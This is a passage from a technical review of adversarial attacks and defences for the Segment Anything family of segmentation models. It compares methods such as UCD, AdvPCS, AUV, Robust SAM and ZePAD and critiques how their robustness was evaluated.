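Wang and colleagues applied the perturbation to SAM 3.1 without further optimisation. The average AP fell from 45.75% to 13.66%, a relative loss of 70%, compared with 68% on SAM 3. UCD probably transfers this well because it exploits something the two models share, so this result doesn't show that it would work on an unrelated model.

The transfer to video was weaker. In clips of 15 frames, perturbing the first frame lowered AP on the clean frames that followed by 4.00 points. Perturbing the first seven lowered it by 5.31 points, and perturbing the first 14, which left only the final frame clean, lowered it by 10.36.

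These results show that damage can persist in SAM 3's memory, but SAM 3 recovers well. With a text prompt, its detector searches every frame for the concept, so it can find the dog on a clean frame even if the tracker has lost it. Carion and colleagues also designed SAM 3 to periodically replace the tracker's masks with confident new detections. SAM 2 has no such detector, which may be why attacks on its first frame do much more harm, though the tests also used different attacks and measures.

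### Defences against UCD

Wang and colleagues tested three defences. Prompt ensembling runs SAM 3 with four wordings of the same phrase, such as "a photo of a dog" and "the visible dog", and keeps objects whose average score is high enough. Head fine-tuning uses both clean and attacked images to train the part of SAM 3 that matches phrases to objects, while the image and text encoders stay fixed. For video, temporal filtering discards objects whose scores or masks change too much between frames.

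The next table gives the results for images.

| Defence | Clean mask AP | Mask AP under UCD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.43% | 18.73% |
| Prompt ensembling | 16.55% | 2.03% |
| Head fine-tuning | 60.62% | 20.84% |

Prompt ensembling alone lowers SAM 3's AP more than the UCD attack does, and when the two are combined, UCD removes most of the AP that remains. Requiring agreement between wordings of the prompt seems to discard many correct objects.

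Head fine-tuning preserves accuracy on clean images but recovers only two points under attack. This would be expected if UCD mainly damages the embedding, since the fine-tuning doesn't change the encoder. Wang and colleagues then optimised a new perturbation against the fine-tuned model, which left an AP of 32.28%, higher than with the old perturbation. The new attack should have been at least as strong, because the attacker could have reused the old perturbation. The higher score therefore reflects poor optimisation and is no evidence that the defence works.

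Temporal filtering reduced the AP lost to one perturbed frame from 4.00 points to 2.54. But it also lowered AP on clean videos from 47.45% to 31.44%, well below the 43.45% that SAM 3 achieved under attack without the filter.

### Training on the hardest prompts (AdvPCS)

*Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, a September 2026 preprint, introduces AdvPCS, which trains one perturbation on clicks, boxes and text together. It uses 100 videos of 15 frames each from the SA-CO data released with SAM 3, and a perturbation budget of 10/255.

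For each object, the attack first looks for the prompts that are hardest to defeat. A language model rewrites the text prompt in several ways. The attack also tries points in the left, centre and right of the object, and boxes of three sizes. It keeps the prompt of each type that gives the highest detection score. For example, if "dog" scores 0.90 and "brown dog" scores 0.95, the attack trains on "brown dog".

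The main loss pushes the presence score and the candidates' scores towards a probability of 1%. It penalizes the squared distance between the raw scores and log(0.01/0.99), about −4.6, which avoids the weak gradient that may have hampered UCD's attack on presence alone. Boxes were the hardest prompts to defeat, so the loss gives their candidate scores five times the weight. Another term keeps the damage similar across prompt types.

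For video, the attack also disrupts the tracker's memory. It lowers the cosine similarity between the frame-to-frame change in memory features in the attacked video and the corresponding change in the clean video. It does the same for the object pointer, a vector that the tracker keeps for each object. UAP-SAM2 is instead designed to make consecutive attacked frames differ from each other.

AdvPCS computes its loss on the detector and tracker, with no term for the embedding. The paper includes UAD as an encoder-only baseline.

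They attacked SAM 3, SAM 3.1 and EfficientSAM3, a smaller model derived from SAM 3. The table gives the average mIoU with the annotations for the three models.

| Prompt and dataset | Video, clean | Video, attacked | Images, clean | Images, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, SA-CO | 70.24% | 4.61% | 78.42% | 3.96% |
| Click, YouTube-VOS | 75.78% | 17.48% | 60.38% | 12.81% |
| Click, MOSE | 62.91% | 15.75% | 56.99% | 12.09% |
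| Click, DAVIS | 67.62% | 25.90% | 51.71% | 11.58% |
| Box, YouTube-VOS | 77.88% | 37.27% | 82.24% | 25.41% |
| Box, MOSE | 65.87% | 27.26% | 76.72% | 27.28% |
| Box, DAVIS | 76.97% | 42.01% | 80.81% | 23.92% |

(The paper's text presents 17.48% and 25.90% as results for text prompts, but its results table lists them under clicks.)

The attack transfers to new datasets, but boxes keep far more of their accuracy than clicks, as they did under DarkSAM. The AdvPCS paper concludes that text prompts are the most vulnerable, probably because they depend more on recognising what an object is. The comparison can't establish this, because the paper tests text prompts only on SA-CO, which also supplied the training videos. Testing clicks and boxes on SA-CO too would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the dataset.

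Extra clicks helped SAM 3 somewhat. Averaged over the three other video datasets, its mIoU under attack rose from 7.45% with one click to 20.58% with four. On clean videos, four clicks gave 83.09%.

Perturbations made for one of the three models also lowered the other two models' scores with text prompts. All three belong to the SAM 3 family, so this again tests transfer only between related models. The team's tests of simple defences had similar results to those on SAM 2. Spatter and colour changes lowered the clean score on SA-CO from about 70% to 40%, while the attacked score stayed below 15%. Removing weights ruined SAM 3's accuracy on clean videos without improving its accuracy under attack.

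### Conflicting results for older attacks on SAM 3

In a third preprint, *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*, Shen, Liu and Ding (2026) attack SAM 3's memory more directly. They point out that the memory can retain traces of the object even when the first frame's mask is empty, because SAM 3 stores features computed from the scores used to produce the mask. Their attack, AUV, therefore pushes the first frame's memory features towards those for an empty mask. On later frames, it evens out the features that combine the current image with memory, so that the object no longer stands out. Computing the loss requires the encoder, the decoder's scores and the memory.

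All three teams retrained older attacks as universal perturbations on SAM 3. Each column uses a different measure, so values can be compared only within a column. Lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | UCD tests: mask AP, images | AdvPCS tests: mIoU, images | AUV tests: J&F, DAVIS videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.43 | 81.65 | 92.2 |
| Attack-SAM | – | 70.24 | 68.3 |
| DarkSAM | 59.52 | 74.30 | 58.5 |
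| S-RA | 58.46 | 23.01 | – |
| UAD (encoder only) | – | 27.15 | – |
| Gradient-robust loss (encoder only) | 21.76 | – | – |
| UAP-SAM2 | 56.82 | 11.58 | 55.4 |
| The team's own attack | 18.73 | 2.49 | 8.4 |

S-RA and UAP-SAM2 barely affect SAM 3 in the UCD tests but remove most of its accuracy on images in the AdvPCS tests. The AdvPCS tests used a slightly larger budget, 10/255 instead of 8/255, and much more training. Wang and colleagues made 200 updates, two for each of 100 images. The AdvPCS team went through 1,500 frames 15 times, which comes to 22,500 updates if they updated the perturbation once per frame. The older attacks may need longer training than the UCD tests allowed. Running them for longer at 8/255 would test this.

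On video, the older attacks come closer to the new ones in some settings. With text prompts on SA-CO, UAP-SAM2 lowered SAM 3's mIoU to 1.18% and AdvPCS lowered it to 0.00%, so its loss aimed at the presence score made almost no difference there. Shen, Liu and Ding tested text prompts on other videos with a combined score for detection and tracking, which was 60.7 without an attack. UAD, which attacks only the encoder, lowered it to 24.9, nearly as far as UAP-SAM2 (23.9). AUV, which attacks the memory, lowered it to 8.5.

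## A defence tested against attacks on SAM (Robust SAM)

The simple defences tested by Wang and colleagues and in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* did little to protect SAM 3. In *Robust SAM* (AAAI 2025), Jiahuan Long and colleagues instead retrained the original SAM on attacked images. They first built an attack meant to spoil the masks for both clicks and boxes, then adjusted only 512 numbers in a model of about 94 million weights to resist such attacks.

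### Channels that matter for both prompts

The embedding holds 256 numbers for each of its 4,096 cells. The first number of every cell together makes up the first channel, the second number makes up the second channel, and so on. Long and colleagues looked for channels that the mask decoder relies on for clicks as well as boxes:

1. Run the decoder on the clean embedding, once with a click and once with a box.
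2. Set one channel to zero, run the decoder again with both prompts and record how much each output changes. Repeat this for every channel.
3. List the five channels with the largest effect on the click's output and the five with the largest effect on the box's output.
4. Keep the channels that appear on both lists.

If the click's list is 12, 40, 87, 130 and 201 and the box's list is 12, 40, 99, 130 and 250, the attack keeps channels 12, 40 and 130. The search needs about 512 decoder runs, which together take no more compute than about five runs of the image encoder.

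The attack then tries to reverse the sign of everything in the chosen channels. With φᵢ for channel i of the embedding and C for the chosen channels, it minimises

L = average of ( φᵢ(x + δ) + φᵢ(x) )², over all cells of the channels i in C

So a value of 2 in the clean embedding has a target of −2. Its loss is 16 at the start, 4 when the value reaches 0, and 0 when it reaches −2. The published update adds the sign of the gradient, which would push the value above 2, so a working version must subtract it. Unlike embedding divergence, this loss has a nonzero gradient at the clean image, so the attack needs no random start.

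This is an encoder attack in terms of its loss, because PGD compares embeddings and never runs the mask decoder. But the attacker still needs prompts to prepare it, because the masks for a click and a box determine which channels enter the loss. Unlike embedding divergence, the attack avoids wasting its budget on channels that the decoder largely ignores. How much the selection helps is unclear, because Long and colleagues don't compare the selected channels with five random ones or with all 256.

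### Success with a click and a box

They compared this cross-prompt attack with one optimised on clicks and one optimised on boxes, each with 20 steps. An attack counted as successful only if the masks for both a click and a box overlapped SAM's clean masks by less than 50%. The table gives each attack's success rate on SAM. VOC is the dataset of everyday photographs mentioned earlier.

| Attack | SA-1B, 8/255 | SA-1B, 16/255 | VOC, 8/255 | VOC, 16/255 | COCO, 8/255 | COCO, 16/255 |
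|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 2.5% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 8.3% | 2.8% | 11.4% |
| Boxes | 33.4% | 44.5% | 19.1% | 44.4% | 12.8% | 35.7% |
| Cross-prompt | 36.2% | 75.6% | 30.3% | 62.9% | 15.7% | 60.2% |

The cross-prompt attack is the strongest throughout, but at 8/255 it beats the box attack by only about three points on SA-1B and COCO. On SAM 2, its success rate at 16/255 was between 32.8% and 36.9%, roughly half its rate on SAM. The box attack reached at most 21.5% on SAM 2.

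This measure favours an attack built for both prompts. A click attack that erased every click's mask but left the boxes' masks intact would score zero. *Robust SAM* gives no separate success rates for clicks and boxes, so the table can't show whether the cross-prompt attack is weaker than an attack built for one prompt type when both are tested on that type. An attack on the combined loss for a click and a box would have been a fairer comparison, and so would UAD or PATA, which need no prompts.

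### The cost of retraining all of SAM

The standard defence is adversarial training. In the version that Mądry and colleagues proposed, the developer chooses the weights θ to minimise

average over the training images of max L(θ, x + δ), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

PGD approximates the maximum. Because the weights keep changing, the developer has to attack each image again every time it is used in training. With five PGD steps per image, one update of the weights takes about six gradient computations instead of one. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) cut the training time by a factor of up to six by starting from encoders already made robust on ImageNet. Their models assign each pixel to one of a fixed set of classes and take no prompts.

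Retraining every weight can also cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities that the new training images don't exercise. SAM learned from 11 million images, and a small set of attacked photographs covers far less. Long and colleagues applied MedSAM, a method that retrains nearly all of SAM's weights, and the mIoU between the model's masks and the annotations fell from 94.0% to 8.6% for box prompts on clean SA-1B images. The retrained model hardly resisted attacks either. The training settings may have contributed to this drop. A learning rate of 0.001 over 500 passes suits a few hundred parameters better than 94 million, but the paper states those settings only for the methods that train few parameters.

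### Adjusting 512 numbers

The defence changes only the convolutional layers at the end of the image encoder, after the transformer. SAM has two of them, each with 256 output channels, which would account for the 512 trainable numbers. (The paper puts the weights in these layers at about 600,000, closer to the size of the second layer alone, so the exact choice is slightly uncertain.)

Long and colleagues don't train the weights of these layers directly. They first split each layer's weight matrix W with the singular value decomposition (SVD):

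W = p₁u₁v₁ᵀ + p₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + p₂₅₆u₂₅₆v₂₅₆ᵀ

Each v is a pattern that the layer responds to in its input, the matching u is the pattern it then adds to its output, and p, the singular value, sets the strength of the response. Training changes only the strengths. For example, strengths of 3 and 1 might become 2 and 1.4, but the layer can't learn a new pattern. If a perturbation reaches the embedding mainly through a few patterns, training can weaken those patterns, along with any useful information they carry. The transformer still computes the same distorted features from an attacked image, and the defence can only change how they are mixed.

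The defence trains on 70% of the attacked VOC images and is tested on the rest. The loss is the squared error between SAM's output and a matrix with positive values at the pixels of the annotated object. The method ran at 11.5 frames per second, compared with 3.3 for training all the weights. Some of that speedup depends on reusing a fixed set of attacked images, as the team appears to have done. Attacking every image afresh with 20 PGD steps would require 20 more gradients through the whole encoder each time, however few parameters the defence trains.

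### Accuracy with and without the defence

The first table gives the mIoU with the annotations under each attack at 16/255, before and after retraining. Higher values now mean a better defence.

| Test images | Click attack | Box attack | Cross-prompt attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 29.5% → 50.8% | 16.9% → 39.5% | 6.4% → 35.0% |
| COCO | 26.9% → 47.1% | 11.7% → 37.2% | 5.9% → 29.6% |
| SA-1B | 23.7% → 52.2% | 17.2% → 41.5% | 8.1% → 36.0% |
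| DAVIS | 30.1% → 52.7% | 18.3% → 40.2% | 7.5% → 37.9% |

The defence recovers 20 to 30 points in every test, including on three datasets not used for training. The second table shows the mIoU on clean images.

| Test images | Clicks | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| VOC | 53.5% → 71.3% | 87.1% → 80.9% |
| COCO | 38.1% → 54.8% | 78.8% → 64.2% |
| SA-1B | 32.0% → 28.7% | 94.0% → 74.0% |

With box prompts, the defence lowers performance by 6 to 20 points, most on SAM's own training data. *Robust SAM* claims in its abstract to keep as much of the original performance as possible, but this is true only compared with the other retraining methods. SAM-LoRA, which trains 144,000 parameters, reduced box-prompt performance on clean SA-1B images to 58.0%.

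Retraining improves the results for clicks on clean VOC and COCO images by about 17 points. This is probably because training on annotated objects made SAM better at selecting the intended mask when a click is ambiguous, such as the whole person rather than the shirt. Robustness can't explain the gain, since these images weren't attacked. Better mask selection would also raise the scores on attacked images, so part of the apparent defence may be ordinary fine-tuning. Training the same 512 numbers on clean VOC images and then attacking the result would show how large that part is.

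The two tables are also hard to reconcile. On SA-1B, the retrained model scores 52.2% under the click attack but 28.7% for clicks on clean images. The first table doesn't list the prompts used in the test. Using boxes, or both boxes and clicks, would explain the difference.

### One defence against two kinds of attack

The click and box attacks compute their losses on masks, while the cross-prompt attack computes its loss on the embedding. If the defence trained only on cross-prompt images, its average gain of about 23 points against the other two attacks would show that resistance to an encoder attack carries over to prompt-based ones. The paper's introduction suggests this reading, but its training details mention only "the adversarial examples in the VOC dataset". If the training set included all three attacks, or if the team retrained SAM separately for each, the table provides little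 evidence of transfer between them.

Robust SAM does not include the reverse case, training on mask attacks and testing on an encoder attack. It also does not test against PATA, UAD or Croce and Hein's attacks, all of which distort the whole embedding. The cross-prompt attack targets at most five channels, so a model trained to withstand it may still be vulnerable in the other 251.

### An attacker who knows the defence

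Long and colleagues define the defence's task as recovering the masks for a given set of attacked images, and they report no attack computed on the retrained model. Their tests therefore seem to measure how well attacks transfer from the original SAM to a version with different weights. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken this transfer, as Xia and colleagues found with the medical and shadow models, which had not been trained to resist attacks.

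A simplified example with invented numbers shows the problem. Suppose two features, h₁ and h₂, both equal 1 on the clean image, and a pixel belongs to the mask if its score, p₁h₁ + p₂h₂, is above zero. The attacker can lower one feature by 2. The strengths p₁ and p₂ are 3 and 1 in the original model, and retraining changes them to 0.5 and 2.

| Image | Score, original model | Score, retrained model |
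|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 2.5 |
| Attack on h₁ | −2 | 1.5 |
| Attack on h₂ | 2 | −1.5 |

An attacker who knows only the original model lowers h₁. The retrained model withstands this attack and appears robust. An attacker who knows the new strengths lowers h₂ instead and removes the pixel. The example doesn't prove that Robust SAM would fail against such an attacker, but a test with perturbations made against the original model can't rule that out.

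*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, by an attacker who uses knowledge of the defence and respects only the agreed limits, such as the budget. It also suggests running several attacks and counting only the most damaging one for each image. If one attack reduces the scores on two images to 20% and 60%, and another reduces them to 60% and 20%, each attack leaves an average of 40%, but an attacker who chooses the stronger attack for each image leaves an average of 20%. Robust SAM's results average each attack separately, so even with the old perturbations, the worst-case scores are probably lower than those in the table.

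Adaptive tests can also be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences for classifiers, nearly all of which had already been tested with some adaptive attack. They recommend attacking the complete defence and warn that training on a weak attack leaves a model open to stronger ones. Croce and colleagues similarly found that existing attacks made semantic-segmentation models look far more robust than they were, and that some adversarially trained models had no robustness at all. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (2024) later gathered 22 supposedly robust models to test with a set of attacks.

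An adaptive attack on Robust SAM would need no new technique. The attacker would load the retrained weights, repeat the search for important channels and run PGD through the new model, with more steps and several random starts. SAM's multi-crop generator shows why defences should be tested this way. It recovered some objects when the attack ignored the crops, but did worse once Croce and Hein included crops in the optimisation.

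### Three encoders instead of one (ZePAD)

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, address the situation in which an attacker uses a public encoder to attack the models built on it. Their defence, ZePAD, combines three encoders. Two are public ones that the defender fine-tunes on attacked images, and the third learns only from the defender's own clean images. Each encoder has its own classifier, and ZePAD averages the three predictions, giving more weight to confident ones. If m is the highest class probability that a classifier assigns, its weight is proportional to

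m · e^(3(m − 0.5))

If the three classifiers' highest probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, they receive about 70%, 19% and 12% of the weight, respectively. The third encoder should be most confident on clean images, and the other two on attacked ones.

In tests on CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, ZePAD raised average accuracy under a universal attack at 10/255 from 22.41% to 78.27%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 93%. When the attacker knew both public encoders, ZePAD classified 80.05% of attacked images correctly, but clean accuracy fell from 94.81% to 92.87%.

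Lei and colleagues call the second test white-box, but the attacker knows only the public encoders, not the fine-tuned weights, the private third encoder or the rule for combining the encoders. These omissions may matter a lot, because an attacker with access to all three encoders could optimise a perturbation against them together. In another test, combining three encoders without any adversarial fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack from 35.46% to 59.40%, presumably because a perturbation made for one encoder transfers poorly to the others.

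All the tests involve classification except one image-retrieval experiment, and Lei and colleagues leave SAM to future work. ZePAD's weighting depends on class probabilities, which SAM doesn't produce. SAM's mask decoder also takes embeddings in the form that SAM's own encoder produces, so a different encoder would need training to match it. Using three encoders of SAM's size would roughly triple the computation for image encoding, SAM's most compute-intensive step.
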